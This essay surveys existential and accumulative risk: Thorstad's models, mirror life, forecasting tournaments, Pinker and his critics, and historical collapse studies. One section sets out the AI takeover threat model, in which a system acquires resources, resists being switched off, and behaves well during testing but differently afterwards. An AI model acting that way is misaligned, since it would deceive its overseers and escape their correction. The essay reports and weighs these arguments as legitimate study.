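A reader can reject Bostrom's calculation and still give priority to preventing extinction. According to the EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, *The Precipice* discusses five moral foundations for reducing existential risk, including concern for the future, for people alive today, and for what the present generation owes to the past. An event that killed everyone would be the worst disaster in history even if only present deaths counted. Concern for the present and the past supports strong efforts to prevent extinction, but it doesn't make extinction a million times worse than a disaster that leaves a few survivors.

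### Repeated risk across centuries

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the moral premises but disputes the calculations. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is very high should therefore place less value on reducing it now, because even if humanity survives this century, it must still face the dangers of later ones.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of an existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is

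v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At Ord's figure of one in six, this comes to five centuries, a very long way from a billion years. Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which is this century's value plus the expected value of all the later ones. The gain is therefore

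fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth as much as one century, and eliminating it is worth as much as one century. That is still a large benefit, but ordinary causes such as reducing poverty could compete with it.

Reducing risk now again has astronomical value if risk is high today but will later become very low for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after Carl Sagan's phrase. Ord, who holds a version of it, calls the present level of risk unsustainable and expects that within a few centuries humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. If this century's risk is one in six and every later century's is one in 100,000, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,700 centuries.

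Thorstad replies that the fall in risk would have to be steep and lasting, and that the usual arguments do not show that it would be. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from asteroids but perhaps not from a hostile AI. Growing wiser might also lower the risk, but Ord himself says that wisdom has so far lagged behind power. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that Bostrom's tiny reduction is larger than it looks, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its average risk per century below about one in 540,000.

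But Ord's supporters don't need to be confident in the time of perils. Even a 1% chance of the steep fall described above would make the same reduction worth about 17 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in Thorstad's simple model. This answer is mathematically sound, but it relies mostly on a small chance of a huge reward, and many people distrust that kind of reasoning.

Thorstad's model is also relevant to the choice between preventing particular disasters and strengthening society. If the risk starts at one in six per century, a measure that cuts it by a tenth in every century raises the expected future from 5 centuries to about 5.7. This gain is nearly seven times what the same cut would achieve in this century alone. Better institutions might have this effect if they endured, and so might a permanent ban on one especially dangerous technology.

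### Two candidates for a decisive event

Mirror life is the more recent of two candidates for a decisive catastrophe that have attracted attention. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala and 37 co-authors warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

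If that happened, a society's strength beforehand might make little difference. Good hospitals could treat some patients, but they could not restore crops and wild plants across a continent. The warning is more credible because some of the co-authors had worked towards making mirror cells and gave up that aim. The co-authors did not estimate the probability of the worst outcome or show that everyone would die. Scientists are uncertain how well such an organism could feed and compete outside a laboratory, and experiments that would settle the matter could create the danger.

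The co-authors expected that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large effort. They recommended that scientists not try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not support it. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly opposed creating a living mirror organism but disagreed about how much of the work leading up to it to restrict. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. For now, a small number of laboratories and funders could prevent the danger by declining to make or fund such an organism, so it is unusually well suited to a policy aimed at a single event.

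AI takeover is the other candidate for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh traces the usual argument to two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that makes paperclips illustrates both claims.

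Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an especially stark version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train a modern AI system until it performs well, much as evolution shaped humans, instead of designing its aims line by line. Its aims may then differ from the intended ones in ways that show only in new circumstances. Humans, for example, evolved a taste for sweetness because it led their ancestors to energy-rich food, but later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to have similarly strange preferences, no need for people, and the ability to win any conflict with them.

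Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends heavily on humanity having only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. But methods that work on weak AI systems might fail on the first one strong enough to take control, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The two therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

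Critics accept parts of this but doubt its certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that the book gives too little reason to expect a sudden jump from systems that people can study and correct to one that nobody can stop. If abilities grow in smaller steps, developers may see bad behaviour while it is still containable and use trustworthy systems to check more advanced ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to. That possibility weakens the evidence from good behaviour, but it doesn't show that nearly every system would do this. Their prediction also isn't directly comparable with Ord's one in ten, because it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with something like present methods and doesn't include the chance that anybody will.

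### Where the expected losses lie

There is also a statistical argument for concentrating on the largest events, and it doesn't depend on the value of future generations. For some kinds of disaster, a few huge events cause most of the deaths. Such disasters have a heavy-tailed distribution, a pattern in which very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. A common example is the power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is

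Pr(size > x) = x^(−α)

The exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as likely. To find the expected loss from events between sizes a and b, one multiplies each size by its probability and adds up the results, which gives an amount proportional to

(b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

Suppose event sizes run from 1 to a million and α is 0.5. The loss from all events is then proportional to 1,000 − 1 = 999, and the loss from events larger than 100,000 is proportional to 1,000 − 316 = 684, or about 68% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for each tenfold range, using a logarithm when α is exactly 1.

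| Size of event | Share of loss at α = 0.5 | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| 10 to 100 | 0.7% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.2% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6.8% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 21.6% | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 68.4% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

At α = 0.5, only about one event in 460 falls in the largest range, so a society might go for centuries without seeing where most of its risk lay. At α = 1.5, people would learn most of what they needed from everyday experience. Raising the upper limit on losses from a million to 100 million would make the average loss ten times as large at α = 0.5 but would barely change it at α = 1.5.

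Published estimates of α fall on both sides of 1. Researchers often report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so the figures here are converted to α where necessary. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found an α of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Clauset (2018) found about 0.5 for battle deaths in wars between states. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found roughly 0.6 for historical epidemics. If these patterns held across the whole range in the table, the smallest events would cause about 60% of the losses from terrorism, while the largest would cause about 66% of those from war and 59% of those from epidemics.

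Such a curve becomes less reliable when researchers extend it beyond the events they used to draw it. The Second World War killed roughly 17 million people in battle. If the curve for wars continued without limit, any war that reached that size would have about a 4% chance of killing eight billion people, or everyone alive. No war in the data has come close to killing that many, and the formula doesn't include the possibility that survivors might hide, surrender or run out of weapons. Cirillo and Taleb partly address this problem by adjusting their method so that deaths cannot exceed the world's population. The adjustment makes the average finite but adds no information about disasters that have never occurred.

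The shape of the distribution can be hard to identify even where there are observations. Corral (2021), in *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that a power law might fit, but that thinner-tailed distributions could explain the figures equally well. Past epidemics also came from natural infections, which may be a poor guide to engineered ones because an attacker might combine features that rarely occur together in nature. But medicine has improved a great deal since most of the recorded epidemics.

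The exponents for war and disease give good reason to doubt that a long run of small losses is evidence of safety. They are weaker evidence for decisive risk in the full sense, because a society might still recover from a war a hundred times as deadly as average. They also don't count against accumulative risk, because a table of deaths per event shows how large each disaster was but not whether earlier disasters had made it larger.

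### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Some researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction separately. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who had very good records on short-term political and economic questions, and 80 experts, many of whom studied AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and exchanged arguments with other teams. They could earn rewards for good forecasts and persuasive reasons.

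Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold far above those that lawmakers have chosen for AI. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100.

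| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought that most catastrophes would leave survivors. Their median estimates suggest that superforecasters expected about one catastrophe in nine to end in extinction, and experts nearly one in three. These ratios are rough, because the two medians behind each one may come from different people. The ratios differ more between hazards than between groups. Superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe was more than fifty times their estimate of extinction for nuclear weapons, but less than six times for AI, so they apparently thought an AI catastrophe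 was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' views closer. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on shorter-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so that July. Many participants would probably answer differently now, so the 2022 estimates for AI are better read as a record of what they believed then. The results don't show whether the extinction forecasts were too high or too low, because the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the shorter-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

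Extinction can still be the larger concern despite its low probability, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million. The superforecasters gave other catastrophes, each killing at least 800 million people, a combined chance of about 8%, which is an expected loss of at least 64 million. On the experts' figures, the expected loss is 480 million from extinction and at least 112 million from other catastrophes. How the two compare depends on how deadly a typical catastrophe would be, and the tournament's threshold gives only a lower bound.

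The gap between the forecasts also doesn't show whether survivors would recover. If a war left 100 million people who never rebuilt, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe, but the tournament would have counted it only as a catastrophe. A slow decline could fall outside both categories for decades. If hunger and disorder reduced the population by 1% a year, the loss in any five-year period would be about 5%, too little to count as a catastrophe, but after seventy years less than half the original population would remain.

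## The view that societies adapt to technological harms

Some writers accept that new technologies do harm but doubt that the harm will add up to a catastrophe, because people notice it, respond, and usually bring it under control. A decline that took seventy years would also give a society that long to respond.

### How many plots could succeed

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the fear that technology will let almost anyone commit mass murder. He argues that only some people want to kill on that scale, only some of those could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, and only some of their schemes would work. Of those that did, only some would end civilization rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

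Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, one in a thousand of those is competent, one competent attacker in a hundred succeeds, and one success in a hundred ends civilization. In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 would want to commit mass murder, eight of them would be competent, and the chance that any of them ended civilization would be about 0.08%. Pinker's argument is a good corrective to accounts that skip the steps between a recipe on the internet and the end of the world. But if new tools raised the competent share from one in a thousand to one in ten and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to about 8%. His argument therefore depends on the other proportions staying small as competence spreads.

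Societies might adapt to technological harms partly because large plots are hard to keep secret. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article about a bet between the two men, Pinker argues that a single evil genius rarely pulls off a technological feat, and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complex plots. If each member of a plot had a 10% chance of giving it away, a plot of ten people would stay secret about 35% of the time, a plot of fifty about 0.5% of the time, and a lone attacker's plot 90% of the time. This protection therefore depends on the work needing many people, and software that replaced most of the accomplices would remove most of it.

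The record of bioterrorism so far supports Pinker's view. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning but killed no one, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Pinker also points out that experts have predicted nuclear terrorism for decades and it has never happened. Rees replies, in the article about the bet, that even one success would be too many if the damage cascaded around the world.

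### Problems that people solve

In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker argues that a growing list of imaginable disasters is not evidence of growing danger. People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and commentators who predict doom seem more serious than those who don't. His main example is the Y2K bug, a flaw in old programs that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of falling planes and melting reactors, and governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker says many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no problems either.

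Pinker regards other threats as real but solvable. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Governments stopped most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, acted to protect the ozone layer, and cut nuclear arsenals by 85%. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker (2019) adds that solutions create new problems, which people must then solve. Earlier media spread fakes and conspiracy theories until people found ways to counter them, and he expects the same of social media. If he is right, society would go through a bad period but recover from the flood of false videos and documents in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

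A weakness in this argument is that people can get steadily better at dealing with a harm while the harm itself keeps growing. Pinker counts it as progress that the world emits 44% less carbon dioxide per dollar of output than it used to. But output grew faster than that ratio fell, so total emissions rose, and the climate responds to the total.

The science writer Oliver Morton made a similar objection to Rees, arguing that defences will evolve in step with threats. For example, spammers keep finding new tricks and filters are updated to catch them, but email remains usable. Defences can evolve this way only if the defenders survive each round and learn from it. That holds for most frauds, software attacks and disease outbreaks, so Morton's objection is strong when applied to the small, repeated harms in the accumulative view. It is much weaker when applied to an engineered pathogen that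 could kill billions of people on its first release.

Pinker also thinks that alarm itself does damage. Fear of Iraqi weapons that did not exist helped justify the 2003 invasion. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The survey doesn't show which belief caused the other, or whether warnings caused either.

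Pinker does worry about climate change, nuclear war, economic stagnation and authoritarian populism, which he names in a letter that the blog Why Evolution Is True published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Most of these threats develop slowly, so his list overlaps with the dangers that concern Kasirzadeh and Kuhlemann. Unlike them, he expects institutions to keep responding.

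### Which of Torres's criticisms hold

Émile Torres, Beard's co-author on the history of the field described earlier, went through part of Pinker's chapter on existential threats almost sentence by sentence, and put the case to a wider audience in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019). Torres agrees that violence has declined and that people live better than they used to, but thinks the danger of catastrophe can grow despite that progress. This is the most important of the criticisms, and it is correct, because figures on homicide or literacy cover ordinary years and are of very little use in judging the risk of an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

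A good record may also reflect what attackers could not yet do. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, raised this problem about Pinker's earlier work on violence. Schneier thought moral progress was roughly linear while the destructive power of a few extremists might be growing exponentially, so Pinker was in effect betting that destructive power would not overtake moral progress. Suppose the share of people willing to attack halves every fifty years, while the number able to do so doubles every ten. After fifty years, there would be 16 times as many people both willing and able. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how the danger could grow even if Pinker is right about the trend in violence.

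Pinker's chapter stresses how hard it would be to engineer a deadly germ. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, another response to the book, answers by citing the synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, as an example of how the ability to make viruses has grown. A Canadian team reported that work in 2018. It shows that making such a virus is possible, but the team were trained scientists with a laboratory, so it does not show that a lone amateur could do the same.

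Torres adds that nobody could look back on a history that included human extinction. This observation selection effect is a good reason not to treat survival so far as strong evidence against extinction. But it doesn't explain the absence of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist killing a million people with a pathogen, because survivors would have recorded them.

Pinker calls the probabilities of exotic disasters "minuscule or unknown", but "minuscule" and "unknown" support different conclusions. He argues that a stated chance of one in a thousand only measures the speaker's confidence, and that curves fitted to past wars are unreliable for the largest ones. If so, he cannot know that the chances are minuscule. Torres replies that a modest amount of research is justified when all anyone knows is that very bad things can happen. That seems right, though the estimate Torres offers is weak.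 It comes from an informal survey of experts that gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, more than three times the domain experts' later median in the forecasting tournament.

On Y2K, Torres points out that the newspaper article Pinker cited reported real grounds for concern, and that the United States Senate's final report concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, at a cost perhaps 30% higher than necessary. The businesses that did nothing are evidence for Pinker's view, but some of them may have used programs that manufacturers had already fixed, or depended less on computers. If the Senate was right, Y2K was a real threat and an even better example of adaptation, because programmers around the world fixed a shared flaw before it did much damage. Unlike Y2K, however, most dangers do not have a date known in advance.

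Torres is also right that technology can protect people from natural hazards such as asteroids and still give them new ways to kill one another. Pinker argues that technology has made this a uniquely safe era because people may soon be able to deflect asteroids. But Ord estimates that the man-made risks are far larger than the natural ones, so technology would increase the danger overall.

Pinker's arguments about AI have aged worst. He argued that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, since even his food processor has a safety guard. But people who worry about AI takeover expect developers to build safeguards that then fail, for instance because a system behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. Torres objected that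 Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the experts who were not worried. Pinker replied that Russell saw reasons for optimism, but someone can be optimistic about solving a problem and still think it serious. In 2019 Pinker reported that many experts thought neural networks of the time had hit a wall, and wrote that a translation network could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Language models built from neural networks now do both routinely. Their progress doesn't show that a takeover is likely, but it removes one of his reasons for dismissing it.

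The complaint that attracted the most attention concerns quotations. Pinker quoted the political economist Eric Zencey on how seductive apocalyptic thinking is, though Zencey believed an ecological apocalypse was a real prospect. Pinker said he had borrowed an apt phrase and attributed no position to Zencey. The quotation could easily have misled readers, but correcting it would not affect the argument about willing and competent attackers.

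### AI as a normal technology

Pinker's book says little about how fast new harms might arrive. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, address that question for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually, as a tool, and keep control of it. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

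*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slower process by which people adopt the products and reorganize their lives around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Society adapts much later, perhaps by coming to expect software made for each person. Invention can advance very fast without speeding up this adaptation. Factories had access to electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

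Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives institutions time to adapt.

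*AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience as the overarching policy for catastrophic risks. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email will advertise shoes or steal passwords, so training a language model to refuse is a poor defence against misuse. Email filters and browsers that block fraudulent sites work better, and they work no matter who wrote the message. The two computer scientists also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems, which is Manheim's common-cause problem.

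Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power, erode trust and help authoritarian governments, and they think these dangers matter more than takeover if AI is a normal technology. They compare this emphasis to Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Her scenario depends heavily on attackers, however, while they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They accept much of her account of harms building up, and they think the result could be extremely serious, but they think civilization is unlikely to collapse for good, as it does in her scenario.

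According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, their argument does not count against laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. Slow adoption gives reason to expect time to prepare for later harms, but it does not justify leaving present ones alone.

### Faster AI and the replies of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their thesis. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they denied that any threshold of capability would lead to sudden effects. They published a guide to the original essay that September and are expanding it into a book.

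AI systems have improved greatly since then, and critics have returned to the essay. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a writer who posts as oliviahelens calls the essay's flaws significant and suggests that it remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. The writer acknowledges heavy overlap with an earlier reply, the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Even if wishful thinking explains the essay's popularity, it has no bearing on whether adoption will be slow.

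Better test results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they never claimed that the technology itself would improve slowly. Their position would be weaker if organizations quickly handed high-stakes decisions to AI, or if serious harms spread before anyone could respond. The comparison with electricity may fail because a capable AI system could help a company reorganize itself to use more AI, whereas an electric motor could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. AI also reaches users through phones and computers they already own.

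The delay also protects against some harms more than others. A hospital waits for trials and regulators before it adopts a new system, but a criminal does not, and a developer may run a powerful system on its own computers long before anyone sells it. Slow diffusion would give societies time to adapt to harms that need wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but much less time to prepare for an attack that needs only one user.

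### One harm at a time, or all at once

Even if people can manage each harm, they may not be able to manage all of them at the rate they arrive. Suppose that an agency needs about five weeks to deal with an average harm, so that it can handle ten a year, one after another. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, in which harms arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from a harm's arrival to its resolution is

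1 / (μ − λ) years

where μ is the number of harms that the agency can handle in a year and λ is the number that arrive.

| New harms per year | Average time until the agency resolves one |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 10 weeks |
| 8 | 6 months |
| 9 | 1 year |
| 9.5 | 2 years |
| 9.9 | 10 years |
| 10 or more | The backlog grows without limit |

All the harms in this table are equally hard to fix. When 9.9 new ones appear each year, the agency could still fix any one of them in about five weeks if it had nothing else to do, but the average harm goes on doing damage for a decade. An observer who studied each case separately would correctly conclude that it was manageable.

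The model also shows why building resilience can be worthwhile. If 9.5 harms arrive each year and the agency expands enough to handle twelve instead of ten, the average time to resolve a harm falls from two years to about five months. But if unresolved harms use up staff, money or public trust, so that the agency can handle only nine a year, it can no longer keep up with the same 9.5 harms. This is a simplified version of Kasirzadeh's argument. Real societies can handle more harms than the model suggests, because they have many agencies working in parallel and one solution often deals with many harms, as a security patch does. But many problems must also share the same courts, legislatures and budgets.

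Pinker has better evidence on this question than his critics usually acknowledge. Average life expectancy reflects the combined effect of all harms, and it rose worldwide from about 30 years in the eighteenth century to 71, despite world wars, epidemics and financial crises. Societies have therefore coped with harms arriving at past rates. Whether they will continue to cope depends on whether harms start to arrive much faster. The historical record can't settle that, so Pinker's argument also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will be slow.

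## Do repeated shocks weaken societies or strengthen them?

Pinker's life expectancy figures show that people have prospered through centuries of repeated shocks, while Kasirzadeh expects each shock to leave society less able to handle the next. Whether repeated shocks weaken a particular society depends largely on how fast it repairs the damage.

Suppose, for illustration, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 points to a shock each year, and then repairs half of the accumulated damage. The first shock removes 10 points. The society repairs 5 of them, so the second shock brings the total loss to 15, and the third brings it to 17.5. The loss levels off at 20, where each year's repairs equal each year's damage. If the society repairs only a tenth of the damage each year, the loss reaches 65 points after ten years and 88 after twenty, and it approaches 100. In general,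 the loss approaches s/r, where s is the yearly damage and r is the share of accumulated damage repaired each year.

The society that repairs slowly also becomes vulnerable to a trigger. It could survive an extra 30-point shock in any of the first eleven years, but from the twelfth year the same shock would use up all its remaining resilience.

This example assumes that r never changes, but people may learn from shocks and repair later damage faster, or shocks may weaken the institutions that do the repairs. Suppose a healthy society repairs half its damage each year, but this share shrinks in proportion to the resilience it has lost, reaching zero when none is left. Such a society could eventually recover from a single loss of 90 points, but a loss of 13 points every year would destroy it. The spacing of shocks also matters. If the society loses 12 points every year, its total damage settles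 at 40 points, but if it loses 60 points every fifth year, the same average loss, the seventh shock destroys it.

*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) reports similar effects in mathematical models of ecosystems. A system's distance from its threshold overstates its resilience to repeated shocks, and larger shocks can push it over that threshold even if they are proportionally rarer. A country that survives one bad pandemic may therefore not survive several in succession.

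### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Archaeology provides the broadest evidence that shocks can make societies stronger. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares 154 population downturns over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. Prehistoric people left no censuses, so the researchers used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. More dates from a period suggest more human activity, and a downturn is a period when activity falls significantly below the expected growth.

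The study measures resistance by how little activity falls, and resilience by how much of the fall people reverse before the downturn ends. If b is the level of activity at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and returns to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A resilience of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no recovery.

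Groups that had more frequent downturns tended to have higher resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups and were more resilient overall. Riris and colleagues speculate that people respond to hard times by learning about their land, strengthening networks for sharing knowledge, and investing in infrastructure.

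The study's measure of frequency weakens this result. The researchers numbered each region's downturns in order and divided each downturn's number by its length. A region's third downturn therefore counts as 30 per thousand years if it lasted a century, but as 60 if it lasted fifty years. Short downturns count as more frequent, and they may also be shallow simply because activity had less time to fall. Later downturns have higher numbers, so they also tend to count as more frequent, and any general improvement over time could look like a benefit of earlier shocks. The sample also leaves out studies that reported no downturns, so it cannot show how populations that rarely suffered them would have coped.

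Even if the result holds, recovery in this study was slow. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and in 86% of cases activity was still below its starting level when the downturn ended. New downturns often interrupted the return to earlier levels, as the accumulative view would predict. A population could score well on resilience even though several generations had lived through the decline.

In *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014) report a similar pattern in forests, which recover faster where disturbances have been more frequent over thousands of years. They warn against applying this to modern human disturbance, which happens over much shorter periods and often differs greatly from natural disturbance. New technologies raise the same problem for societies. Farmers who faced drought in every generation could pass on what they learned,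 but experience with one kind of cyberattack may be of little use against the next.

### Whether states weaken with age

Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues studied the lifespans of states for signs that they lose resilience with age, using a method commonly applied to human deaths. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they analysed 324 premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years. An article on the website Resilience reports similar results from a second database, Seshat, which covered 291 political units.

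Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. This is close to the accumulative view. But the study compares when states began and ended, not how many shocks each one suffered or how well it recovered. Rising inequality or exhausted soil could weaken a state that had suffered no shocks, so even clear proof that states weaken with age would be only indirect evidence that the effects of shocks accumulate.

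The aging of states may be partly an illusion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, notes that a state that lasted only a few years may leave too little behind for archaeologists to find. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled history once a century, so they could also miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates. Wand assumes that every state faces a constant risk of ending, and that a state that lasted t years has a 1 − exp(−λt) chance of entering the records. If λ were 0.01, a state that lasted 20 years would have an 18% chance, and one that lasted 300 years would have a 95% chance. Young states would then seem safer than they were, because most of those that failed would be missing from the records.

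This model fits Scheffer's main database about as well as the aging model does, and fits Seshat slightly less well. Wand's result means that the data alone cannot show that states age, though he does not claim to have refuted the study.

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote Scheffer's study and led the work on its main database, describes another limitation in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). A state's "end" in the database may be a complete collapse or only a change of dynasty or political system, such as Rome's change from republic to empire. A coup that replaces one ruling family with another is little evidence of whether ordinary people could still feed themselves. Kemp also mentions an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

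### What old collapses can show about a connected world

In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse, Kemp (2025) distinguishes the end of a state from a societal collapse, in which government, economy and population break down together, quickly and for a long time. States have lasted 326 years on average, and empires larger than a million square kilometres only 155, but most of them ended without a societal collapse.

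Some societal collapses are much more permanent than others. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years. Its inhabitants eventually abandoned it and nobody rebuilt it, though other Native American communities kept much of its culture alive for centuries. Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but 2.8 million live there today.

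The collapse of a state can help its people. Kemp cites Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30% and infant mortality by 24%, although school enrolment and adult literacy were worse. He argues that historians have taken too gloomy a view of collapse because rulers and their scribes, who lost the most, wrote the ancient records. Such bias is a good reason not to treat the fall of a government as a measure of human suffering, but it does not show that most collapses were harmless.

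*Goliath's Curse* attributes much of the fragility of past societies to inequality, according to the review *The People's History of Collapse*. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) shows how that could work, using a model in which political factions choose between accepting their position and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little discontent is usually harmless, but once enough political inequality has built up, the same amount can bring down the state suddenly. The state is least stable when its rulers are most powerful, so an observer could easily mistake fragility for strength. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and tested the model by varying its assumptions, so it demonstrates a possible mechanism, not the cause of any particular collapse.

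Another model suggests that small shocks matter little by themselves. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (Patry, Morel and colleagues, 2024) adds random shocks to a model of how preindustrial populations use up natural resources. Shocks that changed the population by up to about 10% left the main results intact. In both models, a society's internal condition matters more than the size of an ordinary shock, which supports half of the accumulative view. The models give much less support to the other half, the idea that the shocks themselves cause the internal decline.

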